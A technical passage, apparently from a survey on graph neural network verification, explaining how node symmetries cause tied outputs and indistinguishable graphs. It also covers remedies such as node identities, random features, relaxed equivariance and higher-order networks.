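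Kaba and Ravanbakhsh prove that inputs drawn at random from a continuous range almost never have exact symmetry, but they give three reasons why it still matters: graphs are discrete, real data may favour symmetric cases, and ReLU can make different nodes identical inside the network by setting both their values to 0.

They also prove a bound for nearly identical nodes. Suppose a network's outputs never change by more than k times the change in its inputs. Two isolated jobs whose single features differ by 0.01 then get scores that differ by at most 0.01k. If k is 10, the scores differ by at most 0.1, so a property requiring one of two competing jobs to always outscore the other by at least 0.5 fails for every such pair. A verifier given k can reject that property without a search.

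### Electing a leader

The same obstacle arises when a network of identical processors must elect a leader, meaning that exactly one processor ends up in the state "I am the leader". Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that no deterministic program can guarantee this on rings of identical processors. Itai and Rodeh recount her argument in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Opposite processors in a ring of four are always in the same state, so if one declares itself leader, the other does too.

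The lecture notes *Leader Election* prove a version of this by induction over rounds. All processors start in the same state, send and receive the same messages, and do the same calculation, so they end each round in the same state. A GNN's layers correspond to the rounds, and its shared weights correspond to the common program.

Itai and Rodeh use random numbers to elect one of several identical processors in a ring. In each phase, if a processors remain, each becomes a candidate with probability 1/a. A single candidate wins, several candidates go on to the next phase, and if there are none, the phase is repeated. When the size of the ring is known, this takes about 2.44 phases on average for large rings, but no fixed number of phases guarantees a winner. With two processors, each phase succeeds with probability 1/2, so ten phases fail with probability 1/1,024. A GNN that imitated this procedure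 with a fixed number of layers would also have a nonzero probability of failure. When the size of the ring is unknown, the procedure may finish with a wrong result.

### Ties in a job scheduler

Wu and colleagues verified Decima, a GNN that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. Each job is a graph of stages, with edges from each stage to the stages that need its results. Decima scores every stage that is ready to run, and the cluster starts the one with the highest score. If two stages are identical, their scores tie, and the program around the network must choose between them. The property "exactly one stage starts" then holds because the program returns one stage, so proving it requires no facts about the network.

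The main property they checked was *strategy-proofness*, meaning that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by exaggerating its size. The verifier starts with a case where another job is due to run next, lets one user inflate the number of tasks and the total duration of their stages, and checks whether any of these stages can score strictly higher than every ready stage of the other jobs. The property holds if none can, so a tie for first place counts as safe, even though the tie-break might favour the dishonest user.

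Training cannot rule out such ties. Suppose an honest job has one stage with ten tasks and a rival job has one stage with five, all tasks take two seconds, and the jobs are otherwise the same. If the rival's owner claims ten tasks, the two jobs become identical and tie. The property "the honest job still scores strictly higher" is therefore false for every equivariant scheduler. If the program gives ties to the lower-numbered job, the rival's owner gains by lying whenever the rival has the lower number. Giving ties to the job that arrived first would be safer, but the proof must then cover that rule.

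Wu and colleagues posed 298 questions about situations with five or ten jobs, letting the user exaggerate by a factor of up to 20. They chose situations where the top two jobs had close scores. Their tool, vegas, proved strategy-proofness in 257 cases and found counterexamples in 20. Ties cannot explain the counterexamples, because the definition requires a strict win.

Ties matter more when vegas checks several scheduling decisions in a row. At each step, it lists the stages that could come next. As Wu and colleagues describe the test, a stage is listed only if it can score strictly higher than all the others. If two identical stages always tie for first place, neither is listed, and the search would miss every schedule that starts with one of them. Listing any stage that can at least tie for first place would fix this.

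A verifier can avoid modelling the tie-break by requiring the property to hold whichever of the tied nodes the program picks. This is sound for every tie-break rule but may be too strict, as in the example with the two jobs. The verifier can instead include the actual rule in the proof, along with the data it uses, such as node numbers or arrival times.

The shared weights that cause ties can also speed up a proof. To show that no stage of a given job is selected, vegas can replace all the job's stages with one artificial stage whose internal vector can take any value that any of theirs can. If three stages have values in the ranges −2 to 2, −1 to 3 and 3 to 5, the artificial one ranges from −2 to 5. This works because the same final network scores every stage. On 66 ten-job problems with at least four ready stages in the user's job, the replacement cut the total running time by 51%.

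### Identities as features

One remedy is to give each node a different number, its identity, as an extra feature. The network stays invariant as long as each identity moves with its node. For example, suppose the network sums ReLU(feature − identity) over the nodes. A path with features 1, 2, 4 and identities 1, 2, 3 gives 0 + 0 + 1 = 1, and reordering the nodes together with their identities doesn't change that. But if the software assigns new identities by row after the reordering, the combination of software and network is not invariant, because features in the order 2, 1, 4 give 1 + 0 + 1 = 2.

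Fereydounian and colleagues prove that GNNs can compute any function of a graph, including functions that depend on how the nodes are numbered, if each node number is always paired with the same identity. Training may then need up to n! numberings of each n-node graph, as it would for a plain network. If the identities only need to tell nodes apart, any distinct values will do, regardless of the numbering.

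Identities allow otherwise identical jobs to get different scores but do not ensure a unique winner. Suppose a job's score is its feature minus 0.1 times its identity. Two jobs with feature 4 and identities 1 and 2 then score 3.9 and 3.8. But if the second job's feature is 4.1, it also scores 3.9 and ties with the first, even though their features differ. With identities, whether there is a unique winner depends on the weights, so a verifier must check it.

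Node identities also reduce the residual symmetry, often eliminating it. Suppose the property concerns the output for the whole graph in the earlier example, where an attacker may delete up to two edges from a hub with six identical leaves.

| Extra features | Cases to check |
|---|---|
| none | 3 |
| a mark on one leaf | 5 |
| different identities on the six leaves | 22 |
| different identities on all seven nodes, in a known order | 22 |
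| different identities on all seven nodes, in any order | 154 |

Giving the leaves different identities has the same effect as giving them different features did earlier, so all 22 sets of deletions remain. If the identities may come in any order, there are also 7! = 5,040 ways to assign them to the seven nodes. Because the leaves were identical before they received identities, assignments that give the hub the same identity are equivalent, which leaves 7 × 22 = 154 cases.

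Chen and colleagues use fewer identities by numbering the variables separately within each interchangeable group and giving all other variables a 0. For groups of two and three variables, this allows 2! × 3! = 12 assignments instead of 5! = 120. On the hub, numbering only the leaves takes 22 cases instead of 154 when the order is arbitrary. They aimed to improve training rather than verification, and succeeded on three types of problem. The table shows the total error on the half of the variables whose predictions were closest to whole numbers, measured against the nearest equivalent solution.

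| Extra feature | Bin packing | Balanced item placement | Steel mill slab design |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.8 | 50.6 | 57.7 |
| random number from 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 15.9 | 34.7 |
| identity from 1 to n | 0.0 | 13.4 | 35.2 |
| identity within each group | 0.0 | 8.6 | 1.5 |

The training answers must also be consistent. If the same program with the same identities appears once with the answer (1, 0) and once with (0, 1), no network can match both, and one trained to minimise squared error would output 0.5 for each variable. Chen and colleagues therefore replace such answers with equivalent ones during training.

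### A mark on one node

If a task singles out only one node, marking that node breaks less symmetry than giving every node an identity, because the mark preserves all the automorphisms that keep the node in place. If the property concerns that node's output, the verifier could have used only those automorphisms anyway, so the mark does not add cases. The main drawback is that the network must run once for each target node instead of once for the whole graph.

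Marks also help with outputs for pairs of nodes. In the path 1-2-3-4 with equal features, suppose a classifier predicts edges from the two nodes' vectors. Nodes 1 and 4 have identical vectors, so the classifier gives the same answer for the pair 1 and 2 as for the pair 4 and 2, although only the first pair has an edge. This happens because the network computes each node's vector without regard to the other node in the pair. Equivariance does not force the mistake, since no automorphism maps one pair to the other. If node 1 is marked when predicting its edges, node 2 receives the mark from its neighbour and the network can tell the pairs apart.

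### Random features

Random features work like the coin flips in leader election. Each node gets a new random number on every run, independently of its position in the file. The network is invariant, or equivariant, only *in distribution*. Renumbering the graph does not change the probability of any result, but two runs can give different results even with the same numbering. If two identical jobs compete, each wins half the time. Fixing the random seed makes runs repeatable, but if the software assigns the random numbers in file order, they act as fixed node IDs and the result again depends on the numbering.

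A verifier can treat the random numbers as extra inputs, but "exactly one of the two jobs has the top score" still fails when both numbers are equal. The proof has to leave out such cases and account for their probability. Suppose the numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, and a verifier proves the property whenever they differ by at least 0.01. The numbers are that far apart with probability 0.99² ≈ 98%, so the property holds with at least that probability. For ten identical jobs, all ten numbers are at least 0.01 apart with probability only 0.91^10 ≈ 39%, so the verifier would have to prove the property for much smaller gaps to give a similar guarantee.

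The network also has trouble separating jobs that differ only slightly. By Kaba and Ravanbakhsh's bound, if two isolated jobs are identical except for a gap of 0.01, their scores can differ by at most 0.01k. They conclude that a continuous network needs a lot of noise to break symmetry properly, which might make it generalise worse.

Testing gives a weaker guarantee. If 1,000 independent runs on one graph produce no failure, the failure probability for that graph is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The bound does not cover any other graph in the allowed set.

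### Learned symmetry breaking

Instead of adding noise, Kaba and Ravanbakhsh weaken the requirement of equivariance. A network satisfies *relaxed equivariance* if, for every graph G and relabelling P, some automorphism Q of G gives

f(PG) = PQ f(G).

For two identical jobs, the network may now output (1, 0). Ordinary equivariance forbids this, because swapping the jobs leaves the input unchanged but would have to swap the output. Relaxed equivariance allows it, because Q can be the swap that undoes P. Kaba and Ravanbakhsh derive a condition on the weights of linear layers that makes them satisfy relaxed equivariance, but they note that solving it could take a lot of computation for large symmetry groups, and they leave experiments to future work.

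A verifier can still check one numbering per graph if the property treats all nodes alike. For example, "exactly one job is selected" holds for the outputs f(G) if and only if it holds for PQ f(G), since rearranging the outputs does not change how many jobs are selected. Checking one numbering is not enough for "this particular job is selected", because the automorphism Q may move the selection to an identical job. The verifier must then check the numberings separately.

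Another approach is to predict all the acceptable answers. *Equivariant Symmetry Breaking Sets* (2024) shows that a function that outputs a set of answers can be equivariant even if the individual answers break the symmetry. For the two jobs, the set is {(1, 0), (0, 1)}, and swapping the jobs leaves it unchanged. Checking one answer is enough to prove that both select exactly one job, because the swap produces the other answer.

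Lawrence, Portilheiro and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Equivariant Networks with Probabilistic Symmetry Breaking*, instead use an equivariant probability distribution over answers, which could give each of the two answers a probability of one half. They report that their method, SymPE, significantly improves GNNs that generate or reconstruct graphs. Guarantees for one sampled answer are again probabilistic, unless the verifier proves the property for every answer the network could produce.

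*Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) relaxes equivariance by adding positional features to the input. An earlier method added a non-equivariant path alongside every layer, which can be resource-intensive because a path that connects everything to everything grows with the size of the whole input. If positions enter only as features and the layers stay equivariant, a verifier can keep its existing encoding of the layers and treat the positions as extra inputs with fixed values or ranges. With a non-equivariant path in every layer, the architecture no longer guarantees equivariance even when the positions move with their nodes, so the verifier can't skip any node numberings without a separate proof.

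## Different graphs that message passing cannot tell apart

A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles both have six nodes, and every node has two neighbours. They are not relabellings of each other, because the hexagon is connected and the pair is not. If all features are 1, the toy network gives every node in both graphs 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, so both outputs are 18.

No choice of weights lets a message-passing network tell the two graphs apart. All twelve nodes start with the same colour and have two neighbours of that colour, so colour refinement never splits them. By the earlier theorem, every message-passing network gives all twelve nodes equal vectors at each layer, so the final sum is the same for both graphs.

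### Invariance alone does not cause this

Invariance only requires a function to give the same output on every relabelling of a graph, so an invariant function can still distinguish different graphs. In *On the equivalence between graph isomorphism testing and function approximation with GNNs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019) use the example of a function that equals 1 on every relabelling of one chosen graph and 0 on all other graphs.

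Counting triangles is enough to distinguish the hexagon from the two triangles, since the count is 0 for the hexagon and 2 for the pair. The diagonal entries of A³ add up to six times this count, and relabelling only reorders those entries, so it doesn't change the count. A message-passing network misses the difference because its messages don't identify the node they came from. In a triangle, a node's value returns to it after three steps, but in the hexagon an equal value arrives from another node.

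### Molecules that collide

A graph is *regular* if all its nodes have the same degree. By the argument above, a message-passing network gives the same output for any two regular graphs with the same number of nodes, the same degree and equal features. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (Sato, 2020) gives two molecules as an example, decaprismane and dodecahedrane. Both have the formula C₂₀H₂₀, and each carbon atom has three carbon neighbours. Schwarzentruber points out that decaprismane contains rings of four atoms and dodecahedrane does not. If one were toxic and the other harmless, every message-passing network would be wrong about one of them. Including the hydrogen atoms as nodes doesn't help, because each carbon atom is bonded to exactly one.

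The graphs need not be regular. Sato's other pair is decalin, whose ten carbon atoms form two six-atom rings with a shared bond, and bicyclopentyl, which has two five-atom rings joined by a bond. Colour refinement finds the same three kinds of carbon atom in both:

| Kind of atom | Number | Its carbon neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| junction | 2 | one junction, two near |
| near a junction | 4 | one junction, one far |
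| far from a junction | 4 | one near, one far |

If a network averages the final vectors instead of adding them, it can also give graphs of different sizes the same output. For example, the final vectors average 3 in both a single triangle and a hexagon.

### What a proof covers

Suppose a property requires the network to accept connected graphs and reject disconnected ones. If the hexagon and the pair of triangles are both allowed inputs, a verifier can refute the property without looking at the weights, because the network either accepts both or rejects both. *Theory of Graph Neural Networks* (2022) lists other questions that message passing cannot decide, including the length of a graph's shortest cycle, its diameter, and whether it contains a clique of a given size.

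If the allowed set contains only graphs without cycles, a network can determine whether a graph is connected. In such a graph, the number of separate pieces equals the number of nodes minus the number of edges. The network can compute this by giving each node the value 1 minus half its degree and adding up the values. The total is 1 for a connected graph and more than 1 for a disconnected one.

A proof about one graph also applies to any graph that collides with it. A proof that the network accepts the hexagon covers all 60 numberings of the hexagon and all 10 numberings of the two triangles. This saves work if the user wants the same answer for both. But a proof that a network classifies dodecahedrane as harmless also proves that it classifies decaprismane as harmless, even if decaprismane is toxic and was never in the allowed set.

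A robustness proof does not carry over in this way, because changing edges can make nodes of the same colour distinguishable, as it did in the earlier triangle and square. After one edge is deleted, two toy layers give the values 5, 8, 9, 9, 8, 5 on the hexagon but 5, 7, 5 and 9, 9, 9 on the triangles. A network may therefore be robust on one graph and not on the other. Changing one node's feature can also make the graphs distinguishable.

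### Scores for pairs of nodes

If the hexagon's nodes are numbered 1 to 6 around the ring, nodes 1 and 3 are two steps apart and nodes 1 and 4 are three steps apart. No automorphism maps one pair to the other, because automorphisms preserve distances. But all the nodes have the same vector, so a classifier that predicts a link from the two nodes' vectors gives both pairs the same score. The property "nodes with a common neighbour score higher than nodes without one" is therefore false whatever the weights.

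A stronger network for the node vectors would not fix this, because the six nodes are structurally identical. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Labeling Trick*, prove that scores built from separate node vectors cannot distinguish some pairs of nodes, however expressive the vectors are. Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues (2025), in *GNNs Meet Sequence Models Along the Shortest-Path*, call this the automorphic node problem. As with the earlier path, equivariance does not require the scores to be equal. The number of common neighbours is equivariant, yet it is 1 for nodes 1 and 3 and 0 for nodes 1 and 4.

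*Pair labelling* marks both targets, rather than one node as before, by giving each target an extra feature of 1 and every other node a 0. If we run two toy layers on this label alone, each target ends up with 4 when the targets are two steps apart and 3 when they are three steps apart.

Zhang and colleagues also tested SEAL, a link predictor that labels each node by its distances to the two target nodes. They measured the share of true links that each method ranked in the top 100 when compared with false links. On one large benchmark network, counting common neighbours found 27.6% of the true links, a standard GNN found 18.7%, and SEAL found 48.8%. On a much denser network, where they counted only the top 20, SEAL found 30.6% and the best unlabelled GNN found 62.3%, so separating more pairs does not ensure better predictions.

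The 0/1 labels are constants for a verifier, so checking a property of one pair adds no edge variables. Comparing two pairs takes two copies of the network that share edge variables. *Two-Dimensional Weisfeiler-Lehman Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (2022) notes that labelling requires a separate run for every link. The hexagon has 15 pairs, but three checks cover them because only the distance between the two nodes matters. If all the nodes have different features, all 15 pairs need checking.

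Ferrini and colleagues run message passing only once, then feed the vectors along the shortest paths between the two nodes into a sequence model. In the hexagon, this model receives three vectors for nodes 1 and 3 but four for nodes 1 and 4. The method suits verification if the edges are fixed. If an attacker may change them, the mixed-integer program must also track shortest paths. Tracking these paths accounted for most of the variables in Zhang and Misener's program for unknown graphs.

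### Node properties that message passing can compute

*The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) shows which first-order properties of a node a message-passing network can compute exactly on all graphs. For a network without a global sum, these are the properties expressible in *graded modal logic*. Its formulas combine yes/no features, such as "this node is red", using "not", "and" and "at least N neighbours satisfy this formula".

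Graded modal logic can state both of these:

- "This node is red and has a blue neighbour."
- "At least two neighbours have no blue neighbour of their own."

It cannot state either of these:

- "This node is red, and there is a blue node somewhere in the graph."
- "This node lies on a triangle."

A network with L layers cannot detect a blue node more than L steps away. Barceló and colleagues prove this kind of limit with a chain of L + 2 red nodes. Recolouring the last node cannot change the output at the first, because they are L + 1 steps apart. More layers don't help if no path leads to the blue node. Message passing also cannot tell whether a node is in a triangle, however many layers the network has, because a node of a triangle gets the same vector as a node of a hexagon.

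These limits hold for every choice of summary and update function. Networks can also compute some properties outside first-order logic, and the theorem does not classify these. *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of having twice as many neighbours of one kind as of another. *How Expressive Are Graph Neural Networks in the Presence of Node Identifiers?* (2026) explains that, among networks that sum over neighbours and have no node identifiers, those with arbitrary update functions compute no more first-order properties than ReLU networks do. Outside first-order logic, networks with continuous update functions can compute more than ReLU networks can.

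A verifier can still ask about a property that the network cannot compute. Nunn and Schwarzentruber distinguish between checking that a network accepts exactly the nodes that satisfy a formula, only such nodes, or all such nodes. For "lies on a triangle", the answers are:

- *Exactly these nodes:* false for every message-passing network.
- *Only these nodes:* true only if the network accepts no node at all. A node gets the same answer as the root of its unrolled tree, and a tree contains no triangles, so any accepted node would lead to a counterexample.
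- *All these nodes:* depends on the weights. A network that accepts every node with at least two neighbours satisfies it, for example.

Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks*, study classifiers whose "yes" never becomes "no" when someone adds nodes or edges or switches on yes/no features. They prove that every message-passing classifier with this property computes a graded modal formula without "not", and that a network whose weight matrices have no negative entries can compute the same formula. A developer can therefore build this guarantee into the network without losing any classifier that satisfies it. "Red with a blue neighbour" has the property, but "more red neighbours than blue ones" does not, because adding a blue neighbour can change the answer to "no".

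Adding a global sum to each layer lets a network compute more properties. Barceló and colleagues prove that such networks can compute every property in first-order logic with two variables and counting, including "red, and there is a blue node somewhere". On test chains of similar size to the training ones, a one-layer network with a global sum classified every node correctly for this property, while a seven-layer network without one classified 89% correctly. Networks with a global sum still cannot detect triangles, because the sums for the hexagon and the two triangles are equal. On graphs of limited size, a global sum adds little to a verifier's program, but without a size limit it can make verification undecidable, as in the earlier results.

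### Rare collisions and guarantees

Schwarzentruber cites a theorem that the probability of colour refinement failing to separate two random graphs with n nodes goes to zero as n grows. This is a good reason to expect few errors from such failures on random graphs, but it does not guarantee that a property holds for every allowed input, because a single pair that colour refinement fails to separate can make the property false.

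Random graphs are also a poor guide to the graphs people use. Chemists have made dodecahedrane, for example, but the chance of getting its carbon skeleton is about 10^−41 if each possible edge among 20 numbered nodes is present with probability ½.

Real features can break ties, but they don't always. If all the nodes in each graph have different features, colour refinement separates any two graphs that are not relabellings of each other. But dodecahedrane's 20 carbon atoms all have the same feature, their element. Measured features can also be equal if the property being verified gives every node the same range. With a range of 0.9 to 1.1, the allowed set includes the hexagon and the triangles with all features equal to 1.

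The toy network also gives similar outputs on the two graphs when the features are only nearly equal. Its output on each graph is three times the sum of the features. If every feature is within 0.01 of 1, both outputs are within 0.18 of 18, so a property that requires them to differ by 1 fails throughout that region.

The reply works if the user writes it into the property, for example by limiting the allowed set to graphs where any two nodes' features differ by at least 0.1. The collisions then disappear, and whether the property holds depends on the weights. The proof no longer covers graphs with repeated features, so the user needs to know that such graphs will not occur in practice.

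### Higher-order networks

Bahi notes that adding more layers does not remove the limit. *Higher-order networks* instead keep a vector for every pair, triple or larger tuple of nodes.

Using vectors for pairs of nodes does not always separate more graphs than colour refinement does. Schwarzentruber proves that it does not when the pair (u, v) collects the vectors of all pairs (u, w) in one multiset and those of all pairs (w, v) in another. A stronger version keeps the vectors of (u, w) and (w, v) together for each w, so it can count the nodes joined to both u and v. Two neighbours in a triangle have one such node, while two neighbours in the hexagon have none, so this version separates the graphs.

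Chen and colleagues prove that networks built from linear operations on pairs of nodes, with a nonlinear function applied to each entry, cannot tell apart regular graphs of the same size and degree. Their Ring-GNN adds matrix multiplication, which helps because squaring the adjacency matrix counts the common neighbours of each pair of nodes.

Counting common neighbours also fails to distinguish some graphs. In a *strongly regular* graph, all nodes have the same degree, and the number of common neighbours of two nodes depends only on whether they are joined. *Equivariant Polynomials for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) reports that PPGN, a higher-order network of this strength, could not separate any pair in a test set of such graphs. Chen and colleagues note that the known design for approximating every invariant function on graphs with n nodes may need tuples of n(n−1)/2 nodes. For six nodes,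 there are about 470 billion such tuples, each of length 15.

Larger tuples quickly enlarge a verifier's program. The table assumes ten nodes and 16 numbers per vector, with one 0/1 variable for each ReLU.

| The network keeps a vector for each | Vectors per layer | ReLU variables per layer |
|---|---|---|
| node | 10 | 160 |
| ordered pair | 100 | 1,600 |
| ordered triple | 1,000 | 16,000 |

Matrix multiplication also makes verification harder. For a graph with ten nodes, multiplying two matrices takes 1,000 products, and after the first layer both factors in a product can be unknown real numbers. The four inequalities Hojny and colleagues use are exact only if one factor is 0 or 1. A stronger network also tells more graphs apart, so the verifier has to check the hexagon and the triangles separately.

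If only one kind of structure matters, adding it as a feature takes less computation. For each set of three nodes, a variable t can indicate whether they form a triangle, using the constraints t ≤ e₁₂, t ≤ e₁₃, t ≤ e₂₃, t ≥ e₁₂ + e₁₃ + e₂₃ − 2 and t ≥ 0. A graph with ten nodes requires 120 such variables. These features distinguish the hexagon from the two triangles, but not decaprismane from dodecahedrane, because neither molecule contains a triangle.

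### What averaging over nodes erases

A network can also lose information after message passing, when it combines the node vectors into one output. Talhi, Wolf and Monod (2026) prove in *Breaking Symmetry Bottlenecks in GNN Readouts* that if this step is linear and ignores node order, its output depends only on the average of the node vectors. For example, two nodes with values 1 and 5 give the same result as two nodes with values 3 and 3. Applying a nonlinear function to each node first can prevent this loss. With ReLU(x − 3), the sum is 2 for the first pair and 0 for the second. This cannot distinguish the hexagon from the triangles, because their node vectors are all equal.

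Talhi and colleagues therefore let the final step use the graph as well as the node vectors. This step finds the graph's automorphisms, uses them to split the node vectors into several components, and records the size of each component. The hexagon has 12 automorphisms and the pair of triangles has 72, so the split differs even though the node vectors are the same. With untrained message-passing layers, this step separated 33 of 36 difficult pairs, while standard ways of combining the vectors gave almost identical results for the two graphs in each pair.

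Results on ordinary data were mixed. On MolHIV, a molecule classification task, adding the new step to the usual sum raised the score from 0.71 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. On ZINC, where the task is to predict a numerical property of a molecule, replacing the sum raised the average error from 0.38 to 0.61. Talhi and colleagues also note that the method scales poorly to large or highly symmetric graphs and cannot separate graphs with the same symmetry group.

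If the graph is fixed, a verifier can compute the split once and treat it as a constant matrix. Computing the component sizes still requires squares and square roots, which a linear program can only approximate. If edges may change, the split can change too. Deleting one edge from the hexagon reduces its automorphisms from 12 to 2, so the verifier would need a different final step for the new graph.
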